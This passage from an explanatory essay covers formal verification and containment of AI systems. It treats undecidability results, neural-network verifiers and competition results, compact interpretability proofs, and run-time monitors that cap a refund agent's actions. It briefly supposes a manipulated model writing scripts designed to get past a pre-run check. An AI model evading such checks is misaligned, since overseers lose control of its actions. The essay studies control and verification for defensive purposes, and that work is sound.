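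Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply. They accept that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that a superintelligence would not fit into any such class because it would have to be able to simulate any program and take the state of the world as its input. However, being able to run any computation does not mean being able to take any action. The proof that no $500 refund gets through the refund gateway holds whatever the agent behind it computes. Their theorem assumes that the program has a harmful operation available, and the gateway removes one such operation. For a superintelligence, the difficulty would be to find and close every route to harm, which is a problem about the world more than about computability.

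The paper's definition of containment is also stricter than the everyday meaning. The control strategy must stop every harmful program and allow every harmless one. A box that sometimes blocks a harmless program would not meet this definition, even though it might keep everyone safe.

The theorems apply most directly to agents that write code. Pérez-Acle gives three questions for deciding whether they matter in a given case:

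- Does the agent submit code in a language that can express any computation, with no fixed limit on running time?
- Is the rule about what the code does, as opposed to how it is written?
- Must every verdict rest on evidence that a machine can check?

The refund agent submits only an amount and an account, so the answer to the first question is no. But suppose the retailer lets the agent write Python scripts to process a backlog of 5,000 claims, and wants to check each script before it runs. All three answers could then be yes. The retailer can't choose one easy program and prove it safe once, because the model writes a new script every time, and a manipulated model might write one designed to get past the check.

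Randomness in the verifier doesn't help. If a verifier used coin flips and was right with a probability of at least two-thirds on every program, someone could turn it into a verifier that is always right, which the theorems rule out. The theorems leave room for a verifier that is right about most programs drawn from some population. Insurers work with averages, so the limits affect them differently, as a later section explains.

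Pérez-Acle estimated how often the problem arises by generating 2.2 million random programs for a simple abstract machine, of which 1.6% broke the safety rule. Among the longest programs, which had 24 instructions, an 8-step test missed 30.2% of the violators, a 32-step test missed 0.2%, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. For the secrecy rule, longer tests stopped helping, because about 0.37% of the compliant 24-instruction programs failed however long the test ran. The two runs of such a program publish the same endless sequence at different speeds, so one is always ahead at the cut-off.

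So violations that occur only after a long run are rare in random code. This is weak evidence about scripts from a language model, which are not random, and no evidence about an attacker's scripts, since anyone can write a program that counts to a billion before it commits a violation.

### What a gatekeeper can still guarantee

These limits don't bind a verifier that may abstain, but the retailer then has to decide which programs it cannot afford to turn away. Pérez-Acle calls these programs obligatory and writes O for the set of them. If P is the set of all compliant programs, the gatekeeper needs a set A of admitted programs with

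O ⊆ A ⊆ P

so that it admits everything obligatory and nothing forbidden. If A is decidable, the gatekeeper can always reach a verdict. If A is only confirmable, some programs outside A may wait forever. And if the retailer insists on running every safe program, O equals P, and no suitable A exists.

For the backlog of claims, the retailer could require every script to follow a template that looks up an order, checks that the amount is below $500, issues at most one refund and stops. Comparing a script with the template is easy. Scripts that don't match would go to an employee, even though many of them would be harmless.

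Several widely used systems make this trade. The Linux operating system has a verifier for extensions called eBPF programs. It accepts only programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some safe ones. Proof-carrying code requires the supplier to attach a proof that a verifier can check. Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs, instead limits how much computation each transaction may use.

A crude list can exclude many safe systems. In Pérez-Acle's simulations, the rule "contains no forbidden operation anywhere" admitted 71.9% of the safe systems with three internal states, but only 47.3% of those with five. For the equivalent secrecy rule, "publishes nothing", the share fell from 35.3% to 10.9%. Systems this small can be checked exactly, so these exclusions result from the crude rules, not from undecidability. A finer list would admit more safe systems, but someone has to design it and prove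 it sound.

### Claims about general and self-modifying AI

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes a much stronger impossibility claim in an unreviewed preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. The preprint defines AGI as a system that can carry out any computation and rewrite itself without restriction, and claims that no algorithm can certify that such a system will stay safe until it stops changing in any way that matters.

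Real hardware is finite, but Gumbau Mezquita argues that nobody can certify an AGI across all the finite configurations it might run on. The argument relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 proof that no algorithm can list all the logical sentences that hold in every finite structure. However, Trakhtenbrot's theorem, like Rice's, rules out only a general procedure. A particular sentence may still have a short proof that covers all finite structures. For instance, the gateway's comparison with 500 works the same way on any computer that executes the code correctly.

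The central theorem concerns programs that rewrite themselves according to a fixed rule. Under certain conditions, no algorithm can determine for every such program whether the next rewrite will leave its safety status unchanged. This follows from Rice's theorem. Gumbau Mezquita then wrongly concludes that certification can persist only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing.

In one example, a program is safe if it always gives an answer and never answers 500, and each rewrite adds 1 to all its answers. The theorem's conditions hold, since a program that always answers 499 becomes unsafe at the next rewrite. But a program that always answers 501 will answer 502 after the next rewrite, then 503, and so on. Although it never stops changing, one line of arithmetic proves that it stays safe forever. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that engineers can avoid the theorem by restricting which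 rewrites they allow, though this somewhat reduces the system's ability to improve itself.

The preprint also proves that a checker that sees a system's behaviour on only finitely many inputs can pass every version of the system even though every version misbehaves on other inputs. This is a fair warning about testing, but it doesn't apply to a verifier that reads the code. Such a verifier can establish in one step that a program whose only instruction is to return 0 does so on every input.

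Nor, according to Gumbau Mezquita, would it help to have a second AGI supervise the first, because the second would need a supervisor too. Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, had described this regress informally and concluded that checking a proof makes it more and more probable that the proof is correct, but never certain. The regress is much less troublesome when the supervisor only checks proofs. A proof checker such as the one in Lean can be far simpler than the system that wrote the proof, so the chain can end in a program that people are able to inspect. A bug in that program or a hardware fault could still let a false proof through, and in that sense Yampolskiy is right. (Pérez-Acle cites a later version of Gumbau Mezquita's preprint under a new title, which may argue some of these points differently.)

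*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025), also a preprint, proves that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at the same time. The result depends heavily on how the paper defines these three terms. A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if people assume it is safe. It is an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

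In the simplest case, the proof uses a program that runs the AI system on the program's own code. If the system answers "this program always halts", the program loops forever. Otherwise, it halts at once. A safe system can't say that the program always halts, because saying so would make it false. So the program halts, and a person who trusts the system can prove this by the same reasoning. The system itself can never report that the program halts, so it isn't an AGI. The program is similar to the one that searches for its own certificate.

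The theorem is correct, but "safe" here means roughly what "sound" means for a verifier, and it has little to do with harm. A refund agent that answered "don't know" to every question and then paid $600 to a stranger would satisfy the definition. The definition of AGI is so demanding that a system can fail it on one contrived problem, and a person would have the same difficulty with a program that depended on her own verdict. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that human reasoning is beyond all machines, and they say that practical deployments can use looser definitions. They also prove a similar limit for systems that state probabilities, where safety means that claims with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time.

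### Systems built from proven parts

Melo and colleagues conclude from their theorem that engineers should start from a few components that provably have the desired property, and combine them only in ways that preserve it, rather than build an arbitrary model and then look for a proof about it. Every system they assemble this way also has the property. For example, one layer of an ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of arithmetic and then halts, so any finite stack of layers also halts.

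Other properties are harder to preserve when modules are combined. Two refund modules that each pay out at most $400 a day can together pay out $800, so proofs about each module don't establish a $500 daily cap for the whole system. The designers would have to add a component that counts both modules' payments and prove that neither module can bypass it.

If a system always halts and its inputs have a fixed length, a verifier can in principle try every input and apply the judge to each output. An input of L bits has 2^L possible values, so at 8 bits per character there are 2⁸⁰⁰, or about 10²⁴⁰, possible messages of 100 characters. Better methods exist for neural networks, but the problem is still hard, as the next section shows. If the input length is unbounded, halting is not enough. Pérez-Acle describes a program that, on input n, runs M for n steps and gives a forbidden answer if M has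 halted by then. The program halts on every input, but it complies on all of them only if M never halts.

An exhaustive check covers only one finite system at a time, as Gumbau Mezquita objects, but the retailer wants to deploy only one. It would have to repeat the check whenever the model changed.

A less demanding design uses the judge as a filter. The judge checks each output from the model, and the system replaces any that fail with one the judge is known to accept, such as "refer this claim to an employee". The combined system always satisfies the judge, provided the model and the judge both halt. However, the judge has to run on every output, and frequent replacements make the system less useful. Melo and colleagues regard writing the judge as the main difficulty in practice.

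An agent is a model inside a loop, and a loop can run forever even if each pass finishes, so the judge may never receive a final result to examine. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same paper, discusses this problem at more length. They propose a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They stress that the counter makes the question decidable but does not make the agent aligned.

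The paper's example of a tractable limit is 2⁸⁰ steps, which would take a computer performing a billion steps a second about 38 million years to reach. A useful limit has to be far lower, and it will stop the agent from completing some tasks it could otherwise finish. If the retailer stops its agent after 50 tool calls, a complicated claim that needs 60 will be left unfinished, perhaps with the return recorded but the refund unpaid.

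## Proving properties of neural networks

The network behind the retailer's agent is finite, so its properties are decidable in principle, but proving them can take too much computation. Trying every input is infeasible for pictures, as it is for messages. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 brightness values, and if each may stay the same or move one step up or down, there are about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ versions of the picture. A verifier therefore has to analyse whole sets of inputs at once.

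### Hard in the worst case

Much of this research concerns ReLU networks. Each neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative values with zero. The verification problem here is to determine whether inputs within given ranges can make the network's outputs break a given linear condition. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a verifier for these networks and proved that this problem is NP-complete.

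A problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that is quick to check. Here the evidence is the offending input, since anyone can run the network on it. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also be fast on many scheduling, routing and logic problems for which nobody has found a fast general method. ("Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.) Most computer scientists believe that no fast general method exists for these problems, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

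The translation is easiest to see with a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is to make each variable true or false so that every clause in a list holds. A clause might be "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the neuron ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃) outputs 1 if this clause fails and 0 if it holds. For each variable x between 0 and 1, two more neurons compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero only if x is exactly 0 or 1, that is, false or true. The puzzle has a solution if and only if some input makes all these quantities zero.

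*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set of 100 networks that encode 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables. Four verifiers solved all 100, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds per network, even though 100 variables have 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations of values. NP-completeness implies that, if P ≠ NP, every sound and complete verifier will be slow on some networks, but it doesn't show that the network somebody wants to deploy is one of them.

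### A network with two neurons

Take a network with one input x, between −1 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose the specification is that y never exceeds 1.5. If x is positive, the left-hand neuron outputs x and the other outputs 0. If x is negative, the left-hand neuron outputs 0 and the other outputs −x. So y is the absolute value of x, and its true maximum is 1.

**Bound propagation** passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Its simplest form, interval propagation, computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. If y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and x lies between −1 and 1, each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so the method bounds y between 0 and 2. These bounds are sound, because y never leaves that range, but they are too loose to prove that y stays below 1.5. The method doesn't track that both neurons depend on the same x and can't both output 1.

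**Branching** on the sign of x recovers it. If x is at least 0, the right-hand neuron outputs 0 and the other outputs x, so y is at most 1. If x is at most 0, the same argument applies with the neurons swapped. The two cases cover every input, so the maximum is 1 and the specification holds.

A better form of bound propagation gets the same answer without branching, by bounding each neuron's output above and below with straight lines. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never above (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is never above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines cancels x and bounds the sum at exactly 1. But a straight line can't match the bend in ReLU at x = 0, where the upper line is at 0.5 and the neuron outputs 0. In a deep network, such gaps feed into later layers and grow.

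Most verifiers therefore combine the two techniques. They compute bounds, stop if the bounds prove the specification, and otherwise split a neuron into its "on" and "off" cases and try again on each. A neuron needs no split if the sign of its input is certain. If n neurons remain uncertain, there can be up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. According to *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018), this exponential growth limited the usefulness of general-purpose solvers.

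Many of those cases never need checking. In the two-neuron network, for example, no input switches both neurons on, which rules out one of the four on-off combinations. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that Reluplex, the verifier from 2017, temporarily allows a mismatch between a neuron's input and output, repairs it as it goes, and splits only when it has to. *DeepSafe* (2017) describes Reluplex as sound and complete, and adds that it can often ignore many of the ReLU constraints, which cause most of the difficulty.

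### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype consists of 45 networks, each with 300 neurons, which take five numbers describing the two aircraft and score five possible pieces of advice. These networks were about ten times larger than those earlier methods could handle. The researchers checked ten properties, one of which requires that a network never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Checking a single property took from seconds to days, and some checks never finished.

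The set now contains 186 combinations of network and property. At VNN-COMP 2026, the annual contest for neural network verifiers, three tools settled all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per combination. They proved that the property holds for 139 and found a counterexample, an input that breaks the property, for the other 47.

In the main track, 13 tools attempted 3,373 questions about 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branching and runs on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 questions (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 1,182. The table gives its results on seven of the 24 test sets.

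| Test set | Weights per network | Property | Proved | Violated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice is acceptable throughout a range of situations | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Class is the same throughout a box of sentence vectors | 418 | 662 | 1,080 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | Label survives small pixel changes | 127 | 33 | 200 |
| VGG-16 images | 138 million | Label survives small pixel changes | 18 | 0 | 18 |
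| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Label survives small pixel changes | 123 | 0 | 200 |
| Robustly trained image networks | not given | Label survives small pixel changes | 27 | 11 | 60 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | Label survives small pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 45 |

These rates depend heavily on how people chose the questions. For CIFAR-100 and the vision transformers, the proposers removed images that a basic method could already verify, while some of the VGG-16 questions allowed only one pixel to change. No tool proved any of the 45 traffic-sign properties.

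A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved every property of the largest network in the competition, but left 77 questions open about transformers with less than a thousandth as many weights. Transformers, the design behind language models, contain operations that are harder to enclose between lines than the single bend of a ReLU. The proposers had already simplified these transformers to two or three layers, and the simplified networks label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The field is still moving quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same transformers were in the secondary track in 2025. A year later, at least half the participants voted to move them into the main track.

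The difficulty of proving a property can depend more on how a network is built than on what it computes. The Relusplitter method rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more uncertain neurons, which makes the same property harder to prove. Developers can also train a network to be easy to verify, but this usually lowers its accuracy, as the next set of figures shows.

### Errors in the verifiers

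Software that implements a sound method can still have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. One of them was α,β-CROWN, whose error came on a test set where the proposers had planted counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, 77 more than the runner-up. This may be a real advance, but the transformer set is bad at exposing false proofs because its proposers had filtered out images with known counterexamples, and ACT made ten errors elsewhere.

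Vibecheck finished second, settling 3,108 questions with no recorded errors. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, which did most of the work. Few people would accept its results on trust, but they wouldn't have to if it produced proofs that a small, separate program could check. Ladner and colleagues make such proofs a long-term goal for the contest.

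Many verifiers also treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round the numbers, and the result can depend on the order of the additions. The organisers ran every claimed counterexample on a fixed version of the software and tolerated output discrepancies of up to 0.0001. A violation near that margin can appear on one machine but not on another. A careful engineer would therefore prove a slightly stronger property than the one needed, such as y ≤ 1.49 when the requirement is y ≤ 1.5.

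### Local robustness and behaviour in general

Most of the image properties in the table are examples of **local robustness**. A network is locally robust on a particular image if it gives the right label to every version of that image in which no brightness value has changed by more than some amount ε. Researchers often summarise the results as certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly and on which it has been proven robust.

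The robustly trained networks show what this costs. One of them labels 83.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, and its certified accuracy is 66.0% when ε is 2/255. A network of the same design, trained for changes of up to 8/255, manages only 57.2% and 35.5%. Even with 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 questions about six such networks. (Randomised smoothing, which a later section covers, gives a statistical guarantee instead.)

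Each certificate covers only the neighbourhood of one picture, so it guarantees nothing about the next picture the camera takes. The neighbourhoods are also small. If a branch hides part of a road sign, the pixels change by far more than 8/255. One test set in the competition covers camera movements, which are closer to what a robot would encounter, but a typical movement in it is a hundredth of a millimetre.

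Broader claims are possible when a network has few inputs. The ACAS Xu properties cover whole ranges of speeds, distances and angles. In another test set, two to six numbers describe a controller's situation, and the property must hold for all values within set limits. The best tools settled all 12 of these questions, with six proofs and six counterexamples. The competition's new specification language can also express properties that compare several runs of a network, as the retailer's secrecy rule requires. One such property is monotonicity, meaning that a larger input never produces a smaller output. Tools found violations in all 50 monotonicity questions about ACAS Xu.

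Even a proof that covers every input applies to only one output at a time. An aircraft could receive acceptable advice at each moment and still collide with another aircraft, because the advice changes its course and therefore the network's next input. *ARCH-COMP26 AINNCS* (Sasaki et al., 2026) reports on a separate contest in verifying the network together with the system it controls.

### How close this comes to a language model

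In the competition, the closest thing to the retailer's agent is a pair of small sentence classifiers. One detects when a user is asking whether the chatbot is a machine, and the other handles medical questions. For each sentence, the proposers produced variants with typing errors, changed words or new phrasing, and used a language model to turn the sentence and its variants into lists of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box that contains those lists. The property to be proved is that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

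α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 questions, and in 662 of them the classifier failed somewhere in the box. Some of those failures may not matter, since a point in the box need not correspond to any sentence that a person could write. The proofs have a matching weakness. They cover the classifier, with its 4,000 weights, but not the far larger model that turns sentences into numbers, so a new phrasing could land outside the box.

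Researchers have also verified transformers that read text. In 2021, Gregory Bonaert and colleagues certified networks of up to 12 layers against small changes to the numbers that represent the words. These networks were built to classify reviews as positive or negative, and were much smaller than a commercial chatbot. *ZonoGPT*, a September 2026 preprint by Hai Duong, Thanh Le and ThanhVu Nguyen, is aimed at large GPT models, though its subtitle describes it as a step "towards" verifying them.

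Local robustness would be of limited use to the retailer even if it could be proved at full scale. A proof could show that a few typing errors in a particular complaint don't change the agent's decision, but a fraudster can write an entirely new story. The retailer wants a guarantee about every message a customer might send, and no list of neighbourhoods around particular messages covers them all.

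### Shorter proofs from knowing how a model works

One way to prove a claim about all inputs is to build the proof around the algorithm the network has learned. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out that algorithm from the network's weights. In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues tried this approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 very small transformers to read a short list of numbers and output the largest, then compared 102 ways of proving a lower bound on the models' accuracy over all possible lists.

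The simplest way to prove that a model outputs the largest number in a list is to run it on every possible list. With 64 possible numbers and four places, this takes 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, runs and gives an exact result. A shorter proof could use the model's method, which is to give most attention to the largest number and copy it to the output. The verifier then checks that, for each of the 64² = 4,096 pairs of numbers, the larger one gets more attention by a sufficient margin, and separately that copying a number produces the right answer.

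The shorter proof gives a weaker guarantee because the model's weights never match the explanation exactly. Suppose the understood part of the computation puts the right answer ahead by 5 points, and ten leftover parts can each raise or lower that lead by up to 1 point. In practice these shifts mostly cancel. But a proof that doesn't analyze the leftover parts has to assume that all ten reduce the lead, which would put the right answer 5 points behind. Interval propagation overestimated the two-neuron network's output for much the same reason, by adding up worst cases that can't occur together.

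Shorter proofs generally give looser bounds. Gross and colleagues found that a more accurate understanding of the model gives tighter bounds for the same length of proof. They also found that errors from the unexplained parts of a model add up, which they named as a main obstacle to proofs about larger models.

The gains have been modest so far. In a later paper, published in 2025, Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi, Jacob Drori and Jason Gross studied networks that learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Their proof ran about three times faster than trying every input, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Explanations from earlier research had seemed convincing but gave no useful guarantee, which makes proof a good test of whether an explanation is complete. But the models in both papers are small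 enough to check exhaustively. It is not yet known whether the approach helps when exhaustive checking is impossible, which is when the retailer would need it.

### Agarwal's trilemma

The preprint *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) claims that no verifier of alignment can be sound, complete and tractable (fast in the sense used above), although any two of the three are possible together. Reluplex is sound and complete but can take exponential time. Interval propagation is sound and fast but leaves some true properties unproved. A procedure that approves everything is complete and fast but not sound.

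Agarwal supports the claim with two theorems, one of which is that a sound and complete verifier can't be tractable. For ReLU networks, this follows from NP-completeness if P ≠ NP. For systems that can carry out any computation, it follows from Rice's theorem. Agarwal accepts that deployed language models aren't such systems, because their input length and precision are limited.

The other theorem is that a sound and tractable verifier can't be complete. The argument resembles Gumbau Mezquita's warning about testing. A fast verifier can try only a limited number of inputs, and two systems can behave identically on all of them even though only one is aligned. The verifier must give both the same verdict, so it either approves the misaligned system or rejects the aligned one.

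Like that warning, the argument doesn't apply to a verifier that reads the weights, which Agarwal's own definition allows. The preprint's main example shows this. A system with one weight, θ, takes an input between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the input is greater than θ. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Agarwal points out that systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so a tester who never tries an input in that range can't tell them apart. But a verifier that reads θ can just compare it with 0.05, which is sound, complete and very fast.

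The argument also cannot be extended to verifiers that read weights, at least with current mathematics. If P = NP, there would be a sound, complete and fast verifier for ReLU networks. A proof that no such verifier exists would therefore also prove P ≠ NP, which is still an open problem. Agarwal nevertheless maintains that completeness would fail even if P = NP.

The preprint also reports an experiment in which Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden neurons to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs lie between 0.5 and 1. Interval propagation proved this for boxes covering up to 49% of that region, but not for those covering 64% or more. Agarwal presents this as the gap the theorem predicts, but interval propagation computes its bounds from the weights, so a limit on what can be proved by trying inputs doesn't explain its failure. Either the bounds are too loose, as they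 were for the two-neuron network, or the property is false in part of the region, which is possible because the trained network was only 95% accurate on a grid of test points.

An exact check would settle which it is. Each hidden neuron switches on or off along a straight line in the plane of the two inputs, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 pieces. Within each piece the network is linear, so its lowest output there is easy to find. The verifier therefore has to solve at most 529 small problems, far fewer than the 2³² (about 4 billion) on-off combinations of 32 neurons.

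The trilemma still holds for ReLU networks, because it depends only on the theorem based on NP-completeness. It has the same scope as that theorem, so a developer can still choose a network that existing tools can handle.

The argument about evidence does apply to anyone who can send a model inputs but can't see its weights. The retailer is probably in that position, since most companies rent their language models over the internet. No matter how many test messages it sends, a different model that would approve a fraudulent refund tomorrow could have given all the same answers. A proof about the network would have to come from the supplier, or from someone the supplier allows to read the weights.

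## Proving properties of the software around a model

Although the retailer can't inspect the model it rents, it can inspect the program that turns the model's output into payments. This program, called an agent framework, sends the model its instructions, reads the reply and calls the tools. It is ordinary code, which engineers know how to prove things about. In *Containment Verification*, Royce Moon and Lav Varshney prove properties of such a framework without assuming anything about the model, so the properties hold whatever available action the model takes at any moment.

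### A daily cap on refunds

Suppose the retailer wants to cap the agent's refunds at $20,000 a day. At 100,000 requests a year and perhaps $40 each, refunds average about $11,000 a day, so the cap leaves some room. Amazon's rule language can't enforce the cap on its own because it doesn't keep a running total.

The framework first limits the model to a fixed list of typed actions, where the type determines what values each action may contain. The refund agent might have four:

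- look up an order
- refund an amount, in positive whole cents, to an account
- send a reply
- pass the case to an employee

The framework also needs a boundary policy, a rule about what may leave it. Let S be the total refunded so far today. When the model outputs a request to refund x, the framework checks whether S + x is at most $20,000. If so, it pays the refund and adds x to S. Otherwise it pays nothing and leaves S unchanged.

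The proof is by induction. At the start of the day S is 0, which is within the cap. If S is within the cap before an action, it is still within the cap afterwards, because the framework checks the new total before it pays and no other action changes S. The cap therefore holds after any number of actions.

The proof holds regardless of why the model chooses its actions, because it covers every sequence of the listed actions. A model that a fraudster has persuaded or a bad update has broken can still only produce one of those sequences. The proof also stays valid if the supplier replaces the model, unlike a record of past use.

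Moon and Varshney check their proofs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They declare the model as a procedure that returns an action but has no code. Dafny then has only the action's type to work with, so it must check the policy for every value of that type. The policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) on each step, where s is the framework's state before the step, a is the model's action, e is the event that leaves the framework (a payment, say, or nothing) and s′ is the state afterwards. For the daily cap, Π requires the total in s′ to equal the total in s plus any payment in e, and to be at most $20,000.

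Real code might store each payment as a row in a database and have no variable called S. A **refinement** proof handles this by matching every step of the detailed program to a step of a simpler model that obeys the policy. Here S corresponds to the sum of today's rows. The engineer proves that S equals this sum at the start, when the table is empty, and that each action keeps them equal and produces the same payment in the program and the simple model. She also proves that whenever the simple model's step obeys the cap, the program's matching step does too. Every run of the program then has a matching run of the simple model, so the program obeys the cap.

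A $500 limit on each refund still allowed up to $49.9 million a year in wrong payments. The daily cap lowers that maximum to $7.3 million, whatever the model does, but it may also block legitimate refunds on a busy day in January.

### The PocketFlow proof

Moon and Varshney applied their method to PocketFlow, an open-source framework of about 100 lines. They proved that an agent built on it reads files only inside a chosen folder, uses only tools on an approved list, and stops after a set number of steps. They then compiled the verified code into Python and tested it on permitted and forbidden actions, and it let through only the permitted ones.

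Writing specifications and proofs by hand is slow, so Moon and Varshney had two Claude models write them. In four runs on two example agents, Dafny accepted every final proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the agent. Dafny would catch a faulty proof, as Lean does for *Tether*, but it can't check whether the specification is the one people wanted. A language model that sees the code may write a specification that just describes what the code already does, which the code then meets trivially. Moon and Varshney therefore hid the code from the step that wrote the safety property. They also damaged each proof on purpose and rejected the specification if Dafny still accepted the result.

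These precautions did not catch everything. One example agent reads documents from an approved list, but the template for the rules had a field for tool calls and none for documents. In a comparison run where the language model could see the code, it left the tool-call field empty. The rule "every recorded tool call is on the approved list" was then true only because there were no recorded tool calls. Nothing restricted the documents, but the specification still passed all the checks. When the model could not see the code, it used the tool-call field for documents, and the rule worked. A retailer could make a similar mistake by proving a rule about card refunds for an agent that pays only in gift cards.

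This demonstration uses a very small framework with four kinds of action. Larger frameworks will need longer proofs, and some may gain little from them. For example, if the list of actions includes "run any command", a proof about the list puts almost no limit on what the agent can do.

### What a monitor can enforce

The framework checks each action with a run-time monitor, a program that watches another program and intervenes before it does something forbidden. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) showed that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, because it can observe only what has happened so far in a single run. A policy that must hold at every step, such as Π, is a safety property.

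Schneider gives the example of a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except deliver the service, but it can't make the seller deliver, because the seller may do nothing. Similarly, the retailer's framework can prevent the agent from closing a case before it has replied, but it can't make the model write a reply.

The 24-hour deadline for answers is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it either, because halting the agent doesn't stop time from passing. A monitor could enforce "no more than 50 tool calls before an answer" by halting the agent after the fiftieth call, though the customer would still have no answer.

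A rule must therefore be a safety property for a monitor to enforce it, but that is not enough. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider's *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006) adds that the monitor must be able to intervene in time, and that the intervention must not itself break the rule. Suppose the retailer forbids refunds on purchases that the customer's bank later reverses. The log will show a violation only when the reversal arrives, which is too late to stop the refund.

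Within these limits, a monitor can enforce rules that no advance check can decide. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of a rule that a program must never write to the part of a disk that starts the computer. No algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever do so, for the same reason that none can classify every refund program. A monitor can instead stop the program when it is about to write there. In the same way, a framework can cap an agent's refunds even though nobody can predict the agent's behaviour.

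A monitor can't enforce secrecy rules, because they compare pairs of runs, but changing the program can enforce some of them. In an example from Hamlen and colleagues, administrators who want to conceal a file's existence can alter a program so that its directory listings omit the file. They then don't have to work out whether the original program would react to it. The retailer could likewise remove the secret settlement maximum from everything the agent sees. But if the framework then rejected offers above the maximum, the rejections would depend on the secret, and the agent's next reply might too.

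### Which refund rules qualify

Moon and Varshney call a property boundary-enforceable if its definition uses only the typed actions and their arguments, the events that leave the framework, and the system's state. The definition must not depend on what the model's words mean. The retailer's rules divide as follows.

| Rule | Can the framework guarantee it? |
|---|---|
| Refunds total at most $20,000 a day | Yes, with a running total |
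| Refunds go only to the original payment method | Yes, if the order record includes it |
| Staff approve every refund above $100 | Yes, if only staff can record an approval |
| Every customer gets an answer | No, because the framework can't make the model write one |
| Replies are truthful | No, because truth depends on what the words mean |
| Refund decisions are fair | No, because the relevant facts may be missing from its records |

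To see why fairness fails, suppose two customers each ask for a $40 refund on a jacket after the return period has ended. Both write that the zip broke the first time they wore it. One is telling the truth, but the other has worn the jacket all winter. If their order records are alike, the framework receives the same action, amount and state for both, so any rule it applies must allow both refunds or block both. Telling the customers apart requires evidence from outside the framework, such as the jackets themselves.

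The retailer can add some facts to the framework's state. For example, if the warehouse scans returned parcels, the framework can require a scan before each refund. Checking that the parcel contains the jacket would require a world model. The scan requirement would prevent some unfair payments but no unfair refusals. A framework that never paid anyone would satisfy every rule marked "yes" in the table.

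### The seL4 kernel

The best-known precedent for this kind of proof is seL4, which is much larger than PocketFlow. It is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of the computer. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that its 8,700 lines of C code always behave as an abstract specification describes. They also used refinement, first from the specification to a detailed design and then from the design to the code.

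The proof was 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, 11 of them on seL4 itself and the rest on tools that other projects could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel had taken 2.2 person-years. Student projects and a version for another processor had revealed 16 defects in the C code before the team began checking it in earnest, and verification found another 144. Most were slips such as typos, but even these could crash the kernel or make it insecure.

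Later changes can also take a lot of work. For one new system call, the team needed a day to write the code and less than a week to adjust the proof. Another feature changed less than 5% of the code, but verifying the kernel again took about a person-year because the feature broke assumptions that proofs elsewhere in the kernel relied on. A retailer that updates its software every month should therefore keep the verified part small and separate.

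The PocketFlow proof took much less work, but it covers a far smaller program and only three rules, whereas seL4's specification describes everything the kernel does. Moon and Varshney also have to trust the compiler that turns Dafny into Python. On some processors, seL4's proofs now extend to the binary code the machine runs, which removes the need to trust a compiler.

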